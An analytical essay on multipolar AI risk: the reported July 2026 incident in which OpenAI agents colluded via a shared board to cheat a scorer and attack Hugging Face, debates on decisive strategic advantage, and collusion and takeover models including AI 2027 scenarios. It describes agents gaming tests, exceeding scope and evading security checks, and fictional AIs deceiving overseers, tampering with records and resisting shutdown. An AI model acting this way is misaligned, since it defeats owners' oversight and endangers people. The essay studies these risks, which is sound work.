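In July 2026, agents helped each other to their own disadvantage, although nobody had designed an experiment to test this. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some discovered that they could leave messages in an internal system they all used, and turned it into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

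They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. The agents on the board had usually received tasks impossible to solve in the intended way, so they were looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

In some respects the agents behaved like a single organisation. One agent handed out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and others delegated parts of their work. They developed rules for pausing and vetoing risky actions. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." METR noticed no agents that benefited from the others' work without contributing.

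Having the same weights may have made it easier for the agents to coordinate. They often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense out of context, and METR suggests it may have helped that they were copies of the same or similar models. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Copies that tend to have the same ideas need less discussion to agree on a common system.

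But common interest explains much of the cooperation. Each agent was trying to get a passing score on its own task, and one general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. When METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it found that 97 were interested in the scorer and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Some of the agents that sacrificed themselves believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. Another agent cancelled an experiment because it seemed too risky for its own task. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another.

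The agents' training may explain some of the rest. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. An agent with that training might follow a request from the board whether or not the sender was a copy of itself. The attackers also weren't all copies of one model. About 95% were an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

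METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that took part in the attack, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. METR warns that this may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The basic numbers are more reliable than the claims about motives, because METR had the messages themselves and could trace nearly all of them to particular agents.

The incident comes close to collusion, secret cooperation between AI systems against the interests of their owners or overseers. The agents knew that the attack was outside their assignment and tried to get around automatic security checks, but METR found very little reasoning about hiding from humans. Because all the agents worked for the same company, the incident shows that copies with one owner can form a group that ignores that owner's instructions, but not that the hospital's system would side with the criminals'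 system against the hospital.

### The agents that did not join

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, leaving at most about 50 that didn't. Many of the other 450 or so non-participants had probably stopped running before the attack or started too late to join it.

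METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. A third limited what it did inside Hugging Face's systems but kept using its stolen access. No agent tried to alert a human, and METR's search found at most six that considered it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it." The agents made different decisions despite having identical weights, but dissent was too rare to act as a check on the others.

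GPT-5.6 Sol may have been somewhat less willing to join. It accounted for about 10% of the transcripts METR received from agents that had used the board, but only about 5% of the attackers. The difference could also be due to when each model's agents were running.

Copies of a model do not automatically act together. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board presumably ran on the same weights as the attackers, yet they formed no group, either because they hadn't found the board or because they had a task they could solve. The agents that did act together had a common problem and a way to communicate. They also depended on machines that other people controlled. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process shut them down, and all eleven agents identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then. Activity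 on the board fell sharply.

### How many actors are there?

Systems count as one actor to the extent that they aim for the same outcome and can act together to achieve it. Conflicts between their owners are the most informative test. Suppose the criminal group's system tries to break into the hospital's network while the hospital's system, derived from the same model, defends it. The two are one actor in this conflict if the hospital's system lets the other in because they are related, and two if it does its best to keep the other out, even if both would make the same mistakes on a medical exam.

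| Systems | Do they want the same outcome? | Can they act together? | How to count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Often, if they have the same owner and instructions; less so if different owners direct them | Very easily once they can communicate | One actor per owner, or a separate bloc if they collude against an owner |
| Lightly tuned derivatives | Not in their assigned work, but they may share a hidden goal from the base model | Easily on a shared host, with difficulty across separate networks | One per owner, with a serious chance of exceptions |
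| Heavily retrained derivatives | Less likely, though a planted loyalty could survive | They may have lost some of the ability to understand each other instantly | One per owner |
| Unrelated models | Only if their training or situation happens to give them the same aim | Yes, if they can communicate and each expects to benefit | One per owner, although they may strike bargains |

Exact copies of a model don't necessarily share goals, because different owners give them different instructions. But if the weights contain a goal that is stronger than these instructions, all the copies may put that goal first.

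Retraining probably makes systems more independent, but nobody knows how much is enough. In the Pythia tests, models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data still exchanged traits more easily than models with nothing in common. Those tests involved favourite animals in tiny models, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not how much retraining is needed. A well-designed planted loyalty might survive training that changes much else, since ordinary fine-tuning data would rarely trigger it.

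Lightly tuned derivatives are the hardest case, and the easiest kind for small owners to afford. No finding described here shows that such systems put each other ahead of their owners, so it is reasonable to treat them as separate actors in most conflicts. But it would be a mistake to rely on one of them to catch another's misbehaviour, because the two may have the same blind spots, and the July agents show that models from one developer can help each other break rules they understand. Researchers could test for a common goal by giving derivatives of one base model opposing owners and a private way to communicate, then repeating the test with unrelated models. If the related systems betrayed their owners more often, that would be much stronger evidence of a common goal than similar answers are.

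## Can one AI still gain a decisive lead after weights spread?

Two AI systems can be separate actors and still be very unequal. The developer of a published model may keep a better one for itself and own far more chips to run it on. Long before anyone could download a frontier model, people argued about whether such a lead could become decisive. Most of their arguments depend on how fast the leader improves and how fast its improvements reach everyone else.

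### Why one project might win

An AI has a decisive strategic advantage, by Bostrom's definition, if its advantage is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala's 2016 paper *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*). The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from every existing or future attack. An AI that could wreck civilisation but would not survive the retaliation would still be dangerous, but it would not meet the definition.

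*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, sets out Bostrom's reasons for expecting one project to clear this bar, then disputes them. The main reason is that if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, a project with a modest head start can finish the transition before its nearest rival begins. Bostrom also expects an AI to avoid the usual problems of growth, because all its parts could work for the same goal. Large human organisations lose effort and secrets to members with their own interests. Even a rival that watches the leader closely needs time to switch to the leader's methods.

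An AI might also be more willing than a government to use its advantage. A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, imagines a gamble with a 50% chance each of ruling the world and of destruction. The United States would probably have refused it in 1945, but an AI that values every additional resource as much as the last might accept.

Wu's best objection is that a rival can resist the leader without matching it, and that becoming strong enough to resist usually takes less time than achieving domination. Turning a discovery into power also takes time. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb didn't explode until 1945, and in the meantime other countries could work from the same published physics.

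Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more quantitative objection in the same reading group. He argued that if a billion-dollar project became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. This objection weakens as projects grow, since a $100 billion project would need only a hundredfold gain to match the output in the first example. Another commenter replied that a project needn't outproduce the world if it can steal from it or concentrate on beating its armies. Christiano thought it more likely that armies would confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could be decisive, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without one.

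### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where growth happens

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, and a central question was whether such a jump could happen inside one project. They argued about it again in person in 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky expected that one AI system could pull far ahead of the world by rewriting its own code. Such a system would improve its own ability to find improvements, so each gain could bring the next one sooner. He contrasted this with natural selection and science. Natural selection makes better animals, but its products rarely change how selection works, as sexual reproduction did. People have learned to think better through science, but without redesigning the brain.

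Hanson looked at the record of economic growth. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar proportion, and he doubted that changes in how people think had caused the last two. He guessed that industry took off when the economy became large and dense enough for networks of specialists to form. If AI progress also depends on many specialists who build on each other's work, the gains will spread through the economy and no single project will get far ahead. He added that an AI that can change its own design may not know how to improve it.

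Yudkowsky answered that growth figures are a poor measure of improvement. A new breed of wolf might hunt 20% better but need 10% more energy, and the sustainable population would fall even though the wolves had improved. Hanson replied that he couldn't see how anyone could be confident in a theory they couldn't connect to history or other data.

Neither man proved his case, and later events don't fit either view very well. Published weights and research are the kind of sharing Hanson had in mind, but a handful of companies own most of the large computing clusters, and they form a much smaller network than an economy. Frontier developers use their models to build the next ones, though the work still takes many people and enormous amounts of hardware.

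### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single winner could emerge without a sudden explosion in ability. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave a chance of more than 30% that one project would become able to take over the world.

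Kokotajlo argues that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years is equivalent to 30 years, and technology companies quite often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much, because the companies would still consist of people in ordinary offices. The leading projects could therefore "go quiet", rely on funding from investors or governments, and keep their discoveries secret while using everyone else's.

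The historical claim is less secure than the example of the ships makes it seem, because an army sent back 30 years would soon run out of fuel, ammunition and spare parts that nobody there could make. In his scenario, the lead shrinks to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so he must be assuming a further acceleration.

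Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays the same. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in time shrinks. Similarly, if a rival lacks 120 of the leader's ideas and gains 10 ideas a month, it is 12 months behind. If public research lets it gain 100 a month, it is only 1.2 months behind, unless the leader's stock of private ideas has also grown tenfold.

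Kokotajlo concluded that leads shrink automatically when progress is widely shared, which makes a decisive advantage less likely. But he thought a company responsible for 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain one. A commenter pointed out that spying and copying might not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but didn't know whether it would help enough.

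Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company taking over the US government, not going to war with it. After its own AIs had taken it over, the company would use lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirtier methods, with the help of technology. Such a company would need an advantage over the people and institutions of one country, and foreign copies of its model might do little to protect them.

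### What a lag of seven months is worth

Another commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas and not on the lead in time. He thought it might. A simple formula combines the two. If capability doubles every $d$ months and a follower is $L$ months behind on the same path, the follower falls short by a factor of

$$F = 2^{L/d}.$$

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months, which is a reasonable starting point for the doubling time. The lags of four, seven and nine months come from the range of published estimates for open-weight models.

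| Doubling time | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 | 23 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 | 512 |

At today's rate of progress, a follower seven months behind can do tasks about 30% as long as those the leader can do. If the length of tasks the leader can do starts doubling every month, and the follower stays seven months behind on the same path, that figure falls below 1%.

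The gap would take seven months to reach a factor of 128. It is still 3.4 on the day the leader speeds up, and 16 three months later. If the follower speeds up in the same way at seven months, the gap stays at 128. If the follower instead keeps doubling every four months, the gap reaches about 1,700 a year after the leader's acceleration began.

Kokotajlo's correction can be expressed in these terms. If shared research speeds everyone up fourfold, $d$ falls from 4 months to 1, but $L$ also falls from 7 months to 1.75 because the follower needs only a quarter of the time to learn what the leader knows. The gap therefore remains 3.4, and acceleration widens it only if the leader can keep the speedup to itself.

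Leaks and distillation also reduce $L$. If a rival in the one-month world steals weights that are two months old, the gap immediately falls from 128 to 4. The gap then starts to widen again if the rival can't improve the stolen model.

But how much power a lead in task length gives depends on the task. Suppose the leader's system can handle work that takes a person 54 hours and the follower's can handle 16 hours. If breaking into a power company takes 10 hours of skilled work, both can do it and the gap makes little difference. If finding a way through a military network takes 40 hours, only the leader can do it, so its 3.4-fold lead might decide a war.

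The formula also leaves out how many copies each side can run. Two owners of Kimi K3 have $L = 0$ relative to each other, and therefore $F = 1$, even if one has thousands of times as many chips. A state with plenty of chips might make up for a slightly weaker model by running many copies and keeping the best result, at least for tasks where it can check the answers.

### The models that stay inside

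The published lags compare models that customers can use, but the leader's position depends on its best model, released or not. In 2026 developers held back or restricted several of their strongest models.

A developer's best model can be far ahead of anything generally available, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that a data leak had revealed the model while Anthropic was testing it. In the leaked draft announcement, Anthropic called it "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give organisations early access to strengthen their defences. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. The general public did not get Claude Fable 5, a comparable model with additional safeguards, until June. For more than two months, anyone who measured the lag from generally available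 models was underestimating Anthropic's lead.

Anthropic has no plans to release the model that its August risk report calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. That may well be true, but only Anthropic benefits from the model.

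The evidence on how far ahead Model 2 is remains mixed. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it beats Mythos 5 by 1.5 points, which Zvi Mowshowitz reckons is about a month of progress. With a four-month doubling time, one extra month multiplies the gap by only 1.2. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, so small differences on this test may not mean much, but a gain of 12.5 points looks real. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised the model for internal work. If so, a general index understates its value for building better AI, the one job that could increase the company's lead.

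OpenAI has held models back too. Axios reported in August that the company was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers in September. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the successor hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That fault makes a model less useful to its owner, so an unreleased model doesn't always add to a lead.

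Some restrictions apply only to certain uses. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for September's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, safeguards again block some biology and cybersecurity tasks in Fable 5.1, the general version. The public therefore gets nearly all of the model's ability in ordinary work, but less of it in the fields that matter most in a conflict.

Withholding a model also protects the lead from distillation, since outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. The developer loses revenue, which it may accept for one experimental model but probably not yet for its whole range.

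### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The factor of 128 depends on a developer whose models help it improve much faster than its rivals can. Anthropic's August report provides some evidence of acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases, and AI significantly speeds up its research, though Anthropic doesn't yet believe AI has doubled the speed of that research.

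Those two findings are compatible. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes

$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{10} = 0.64$$

of the original time, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. Even if the coding took no time at all, the factor would be less than 1.7. People still have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and work out what the results mean. For much larger gains, AI would have to take over some of that work or make experiments cheaper.

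The current doubling time of about four months already includes whatever help AI gives. A developer would have to progress four times as fast to shorten it to one month. Anthropic's estimate contains no evidence that this has happened.

But Anthropic may be missing some of the change. Anthropic says in its report that it is less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in its models' capabilities. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the company's February report, with access to some unpublished evidence, including results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it. This omission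 matters because a developer could open up a large lead while people still did part of the work.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* warns that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research. This would happen only if the group's rivals couldn't do the same soon afterwards. At present, rivals can use commercial models that are only somewhat weaker than Model 2, and open developers can use their own. Most of the speed-up is therefore probably shared, so it doesn't widen the gap. Open models have recently fallen further behind, which could mean that the leaders are accelerating alone, but one large jump by a closed developer would also explain it.

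On this evidence, AI helps the leading laboratories enough that the leader could plausibly widen its lead, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

### What past leads between states suggest

Societies with large technological leads have often conquered others. In the sixteenth century, two small Spanish forces brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Commenters in Grace's reading group disagreed about how much technology contributed, since disease, hostages and many local allies also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. His point is fair, so a small advantage in weapons could matter a great deal to an actor that is good at exploiting other people's conflicts.

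A lead over the other powerful states is rarer. European countries conquered much of the world, but several of them had similar weapons and kept one another in check. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks an AI company could keep its secrets better than an entire economy. That seems right for weights, but a training method is about as easy to smuggle as a blueprint.

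The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical case to a single leader with a revolutionary technology. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. The United States didn't use those years to take over the world. One reading-group commenter thought it could have, by attacking Soviet cities while it produced more bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. So a four-year lead in the most important weapon may not have been decisive, even for a state willing to use it.

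Today's nuclear weapons make a decisive lead even harder to gain. In a podcast interview by Rodriguez, two guests argue that AI could improve a first strike without giving an attacker enough confidence to launch one, because nobody can test a strike against the actual target. Even a strike that destroyed 95% of a state's 400 warheads would leave 20, so the attacker would still risk devastating retaliation. The guests think the most plausible way around this is a cyberattack on the links between leaders and weapons. The actor with the best AI could therefore be far ahead in research and industry for years without being able to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, unless it also found a reliable way to disable that rival's weapons.

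### When copies are enough

According to Rice's reconstruction in *Soft-hard takeoff*, Christiano expects no single winner because the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's and can fight back. Two or three rivals would be enough if they had a model close to the leader's best internal one, the chips to run it at scale, and enough independent military or economic strength to survive while they caught up. If they also got most new ideas soon after the leader did, its lead couldn't grow much, and it would be close to impossible for one actor to dominate.

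Most of this seems to hold between the largest American developers, which have similar models and large clusters. It holds less clearly between the United States and China, which has much less computing power and whose open models are some months behind. But China also has nuclear weapons and an enormous industrial economy, so a threefold or fivefold American advantage in AI looks far from decisive.

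Copies of a previous model give much less protection against a decisive lead if one developer automates research and keeps both the resulting model and its methods secret. The same is true if one state controls nearly all the chips, or if a company takes control of its own government before foreign rivals have any reason to respond. In any of these cases, many actors could own a published model and still have little influence.

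They also depend on developers continuing to release open models. If those releases stopped and nobody improved the existing models, a copy would fall behind the leader by a further factor of 8 in a year at the current doubling time. If the leader's capability doubled every month, the factor would be 4,096.

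## Do several AI systems prevent a takeover or change its form?

If no AI has a decisive lead, a misaligned one has to deal with other AIs as well as with people. The other AIs might obstruct it, but they might also find cooperating with it more useful.

### The takeover argument in six premises

Bostrom's argument can be broken into six premises:

1. Developers build AI systems that are capable, alone or together, of taking control from humans.
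2. At least one of these systems is misaligned.
3. Its goals give it a reason to seize power, because people could otherwise switch it off or use resources it wants.
4. Nobody discovers and fixes the problem while the system is still weak.
5. When the system acts, nobody stops it.
6. Whoever holds power afterwards gives humans no lasting share of it.

If all six premises are true, humans permanently lose control. The premises about capability, misalignment and motive (1 to 3) don't depend on there being a single actor. The premise that nobody stops the system (5) does depend on this in the classic version, because a decisive lead makes resistance hopeless. The premises about discovery (4) and the aftermath (6) partly depend on it, because a lone AI has no rivals that might expose it and doesn't have to share what it gains.

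The more AI systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one is misaligned. Suppose five developers each have an independent 30% chance of producing an owner-aligned system. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, but the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.3^5$, which is over 99%. If the five systems are instead lightly modified versions of one base model and share its flaws, the chance that at least one is owner-aligned falls back towards 30%. So a world with many AIs will almost certainly contain a misaligned one, and whether it also contains an owner-aligned one depends on how independent the systems are.

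### How rivals could protect people

An AI that wants the world's resources for itself has a reason to expose a competitor with the same ambition, because doing so removes a rival and earns it more trust from people. If one AI comes close to taking over, every other AI with plans of its own stands to lose, so they might join humans against it.

People might also be able to decide a conflict they couldn't win by themselves, but this would protect them only while the stronger sides needed their help. Native American nations were in this position in the eighteenth century, when Britain and France both wanted them as allies. They lost much of their bargaining power after France gave up Canada in 1763.

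Competition may also make a misaligned AI strike before it is ready. Suppose an AI that attacks after $t$ years has a chance $p(t)$ of defeating human defences. It then has to fight the other misaligned AIs, with $n(t)$ contenders including itself, each with the same chance of winning. Its overall chance is

$$V(t) = \frac{p(t)}{n(t)}.$$

If $p$ starts at 1% and doubles every year, while $n$ starts at 1 and grows by half every year, the AI should wait. After about 6.6 years it would be certain to defeat humanity, but by then there would be about 15 contenders, so its overall chance would be 7%. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls by a quarter every year, so it should attack at once, with a 1% chance. The AIs that improve most slowly are therefore the most likely to attack early and fail visibly.

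Developers create a similar deadline when they replace their models. A misaligned AI whose successor will have different goals gains nothing by waiting for the successor to arrive.

This hopeful picture depends on several assumptions. $n$ counts distinct goals, so publishing weights increases it only if retraining changes the model's goals. An AI that helps design its successor might also pass on its own goals, which would remove the deadline.

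Failed attacks don't protect people unless people respond to them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give about an even chance that at least one succeeds. Governments would have to respond to the first few failures by changing how developers build and run AI, which they might not do if each failure looked like an ordinary software fault.

The equation also assumes that the AIs will fight each other after defeating humanity. If they can agree to share the gains, each has a reason to wait and join forces with the others.

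The best real evidence on whether AI agents would report one another comes from the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which none of the agents tried to alert a human. That isn't encouraging, but those agents were copies or close relatives with similar tasks, so the incident is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it gained from a rival's failure.

### Can an owner prevent collusion?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of imagining superintelligence as a single mind with goals. In his view, people could get very capable work from many separate systems, each with a limited job. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of that report, asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish AI. It concludes that collusion among question-answering systems "can readily be avoided".

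Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as AI systems become more diverse and independent in their knowledge, capabilities and roles. Suppose twenty systems check a plan that contains a hidden danger, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that all twenty stay silent is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, if they decide independently, but 90% if they all make the same decision.

Yudkowsky rejected this kind of plan in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out. They could predict each other's behaviour by reasoning about each other's code. Humans couldn't do this, so they couldn't take part in the arrangement. On this view, the systems' decisions to stay silent wouldn't be independent, because each would stay silent after working out that the others would too.

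Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different systems. A program that answers one question and keeps no memory of it has little to gain from a conspiracy, but an agent with long-term goals, a memory and a way to contact other agents might gain much more. Owners increasingly want these agents because they are more useful.

Drexler's approach also needs someone to arrange the systems. The hospital firm could use an unrelated model to check its system's work, and it could keep the two from communicating. But it can't control whether the military's system communicates with the criminals' system. His argument therefore works better as advice to an owner than as a prediction about a world where thousands of owners run their models as they like.

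### Why rivals might share

Two AIs with incompatible goals can still gain from a deal. If people would otherwise shut both down, each would rather have half the world's resources than nothing. A deal could fail to benefit both only if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, which isn't true when both could be shut down.

They would also have a reason to break the deal. Suppose the two AIs have equal chances in the final contest, but striking first raises an AI's chance to 70%. Each then has to worry that the other will strike first, and the alliance may collapse before they have defeated anyone. Courts enforce agreements between businesses, but no court would enforce one between two AIs plotting against humanity. The AIs also couldn't check each other's honesty by reading each other's weights, at least with today's methods, and either might have hidden a copy of itself elsewhere.

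### A bargain among three parties

A small example shows when each alliance makes sense. Two misaligned AIs, A and B, and humanity compete for Earth and the resources of space. Each AI values all of space at 90 and Earth at 10. Humanity values Earth at 80 and all of space at 20. Any two of the three can defeat the third.

| Alliance and terms | A gets | B gets | Humanity gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B split everything equally | 50 | 50 | 0 |
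| A and humanity: 80% of space for A, the rest for humanity | 72 | 0 | 84 |
| B and humanity on the same terms | 0 | 72 | 84 |

If everyone kept their promises, A would rather side with humanity than with B, since humanity's offer is worth 72 to A and B's is worth 50. B could raise its offer to 80 and keep 20, but humanity could then offer A all of space, worth 90, and still have Earth. B could beat that only by keeping less than 10. Humanity does well here because A and B want the same thing and humanity wants something different.

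Promises change this. A should choose humanity if

$$w_H\, c_H\, s_H > w_B\, c_B\, s_B,$$

where $w$ is the chance that A and its ally win, $c$ is the chance that the ally then keeps its promise, and $s$ is what A receives if it does. The subscripts stand for humanity and B. Suppose B offers A an equal split ($s_B = 50$) and would keep its word 90% of the time, and that A and humanity together would beat B 95% of the time. The table shows how much humanity then has to offer.

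| Situation | Chance that A and B beat humanity | Chance that humanity keeps its promise | Offer must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| People control the chips, weak guarantees | 10% | 50% | 9.5 |
| People control the chips, strong guarantees | 10% | 80% | 5.9 |
| AIs run much of the military, weak guarantees | 90% | 50% | 85 |
| AIs run much of the military, strong guarantees | 90% | 80% | 53 |

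While people can still shut both AIs down, humanity can win one of them over with a small offer. Later it has to offer far more, and if the AI thinks humanity is less than 47% likely to keep its promise, even an offer of all of space isn't enough.

The AIs' trust in each other matters just as much. If A thought B had only a 50% chance of keeping its word, the offer needed in the third row would fall from 85 to 47. So the most promising AI for humans to approach is a weaker one that expects its partner to turn on it.

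Humans would find it hard to make a believable offer today. An AI has no legal right to hold property or sue, and a frightened public might demand that its government break any deal with a system that had admitted to plotting against humans. Governments could set up guarantees in advance, such as an independently controlled fund that pays to keep a confessing AI running on an isolated computer. This might tempt an AI with a 1% chance of winning everything, though not one that expected to succeed.

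Humanity also has to trust A. Suppose people think A has only a 20% chance of keeping its promise. The deal is then worth $0.95 \times 0.2 \times 84$, or about 16, to them. Keeping everything is worth 100, so they would do better to try to shut both AIs down if they had more than a 16% chance of success. If the AIs expect this, they have another reason to side with each other.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

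The best-known story of such a bargain is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the race to build superhuman AI, ahead of a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, and DeepCent uses the stolen model to speed up its research. By the autumn, DeepCent is two months behind, and OpenBrain's staff have evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits according to the result.

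In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In 2028 DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs have different misaligned goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each country's AIs tell its military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, which persuades both militaries to give the AIs more control. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the goals of the two AIs, though people believe it will serve both countries. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

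The second AI made things worse for humans at every stage. OpenBrain's leaders didn't want to stop Agent-4 because DeepCent might overtake them. The AIs then used the rivalry to argue for military power. DeepCent-2, the one actor that understood the danger, chose to take a share of the gains rather than expose its rival.

In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, then questions the copies separately. They tell contradictory lies, so OpenBrain shuts the model down. This is close to what Drexler has in mind, and it works even though the copies share weights. OpenBrain then builds Safer-4, an owner-aligned superintelligence, but DeepCent-2 is still misaligned.

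Safer-4 suspects this, and American diplomats warn the Chinese government. The Chinese leaders think the warning may be a trick and refuse to hand over the weights for inspection. They agree to run tests themselves, but DeepCent-2 has controlled security in their data centres, and the tests find nothing wrong. A rival's report may therefore fail to protect people even when it is true. Nations that distrust each other need a way to check such a claim without relying on the accuser or the accused.

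DeepCent-2 then secretly offers Safer-4 a deal in which Safer-4, backed by the stronger country, gets most of the resources of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few extra percent of those resources, DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own government about an ordinary peace treaty. Once again, the AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement.

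The AIs strike a bargain in both endings, but in the slowdown ending one of them works for at least some humans. The Americans do well, while China's leaders are betrayed by their own AI. Human survival depended on an owner-aligned AI having more power than its rival, not on there being two AIs.

Both endings require the AIs to build a new AI that reliably keeps to a treaty. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this is impossible today but expects it to become easy once somebody knows how to align a superintelligence. Misaligned AIs can therefore make a binding deal this way only after solving the alignment problem, which their own developers failed to solve. Until then they would depend on temporary alliances, and people could offer one of them a better deal.

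### A version with leaked weights

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story by giving OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind and having Agent-4 resist being shut down. It also makes DeepCent's model explicitly a derivative, since the company fine-tunes the stolen Agent-2 and calls the result Deep-1.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned, so it helps Chinese hackers steal its weights. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two join forces. Each needs the other to take over. American officials then have Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's model that is aligned with its owner, test each other. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but they are enough for the President to order Agent-4 shut down.

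At that point Agent-4 puts its own weights online. It tells dozens of governments that the United States wants to dominate them and that it can help them resist. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse American inspections and start using it. Agent-4 now has many more nominal owners, but it has learned to prevent anyone from changing its goals, so all these governments are running the same misaligned AI.

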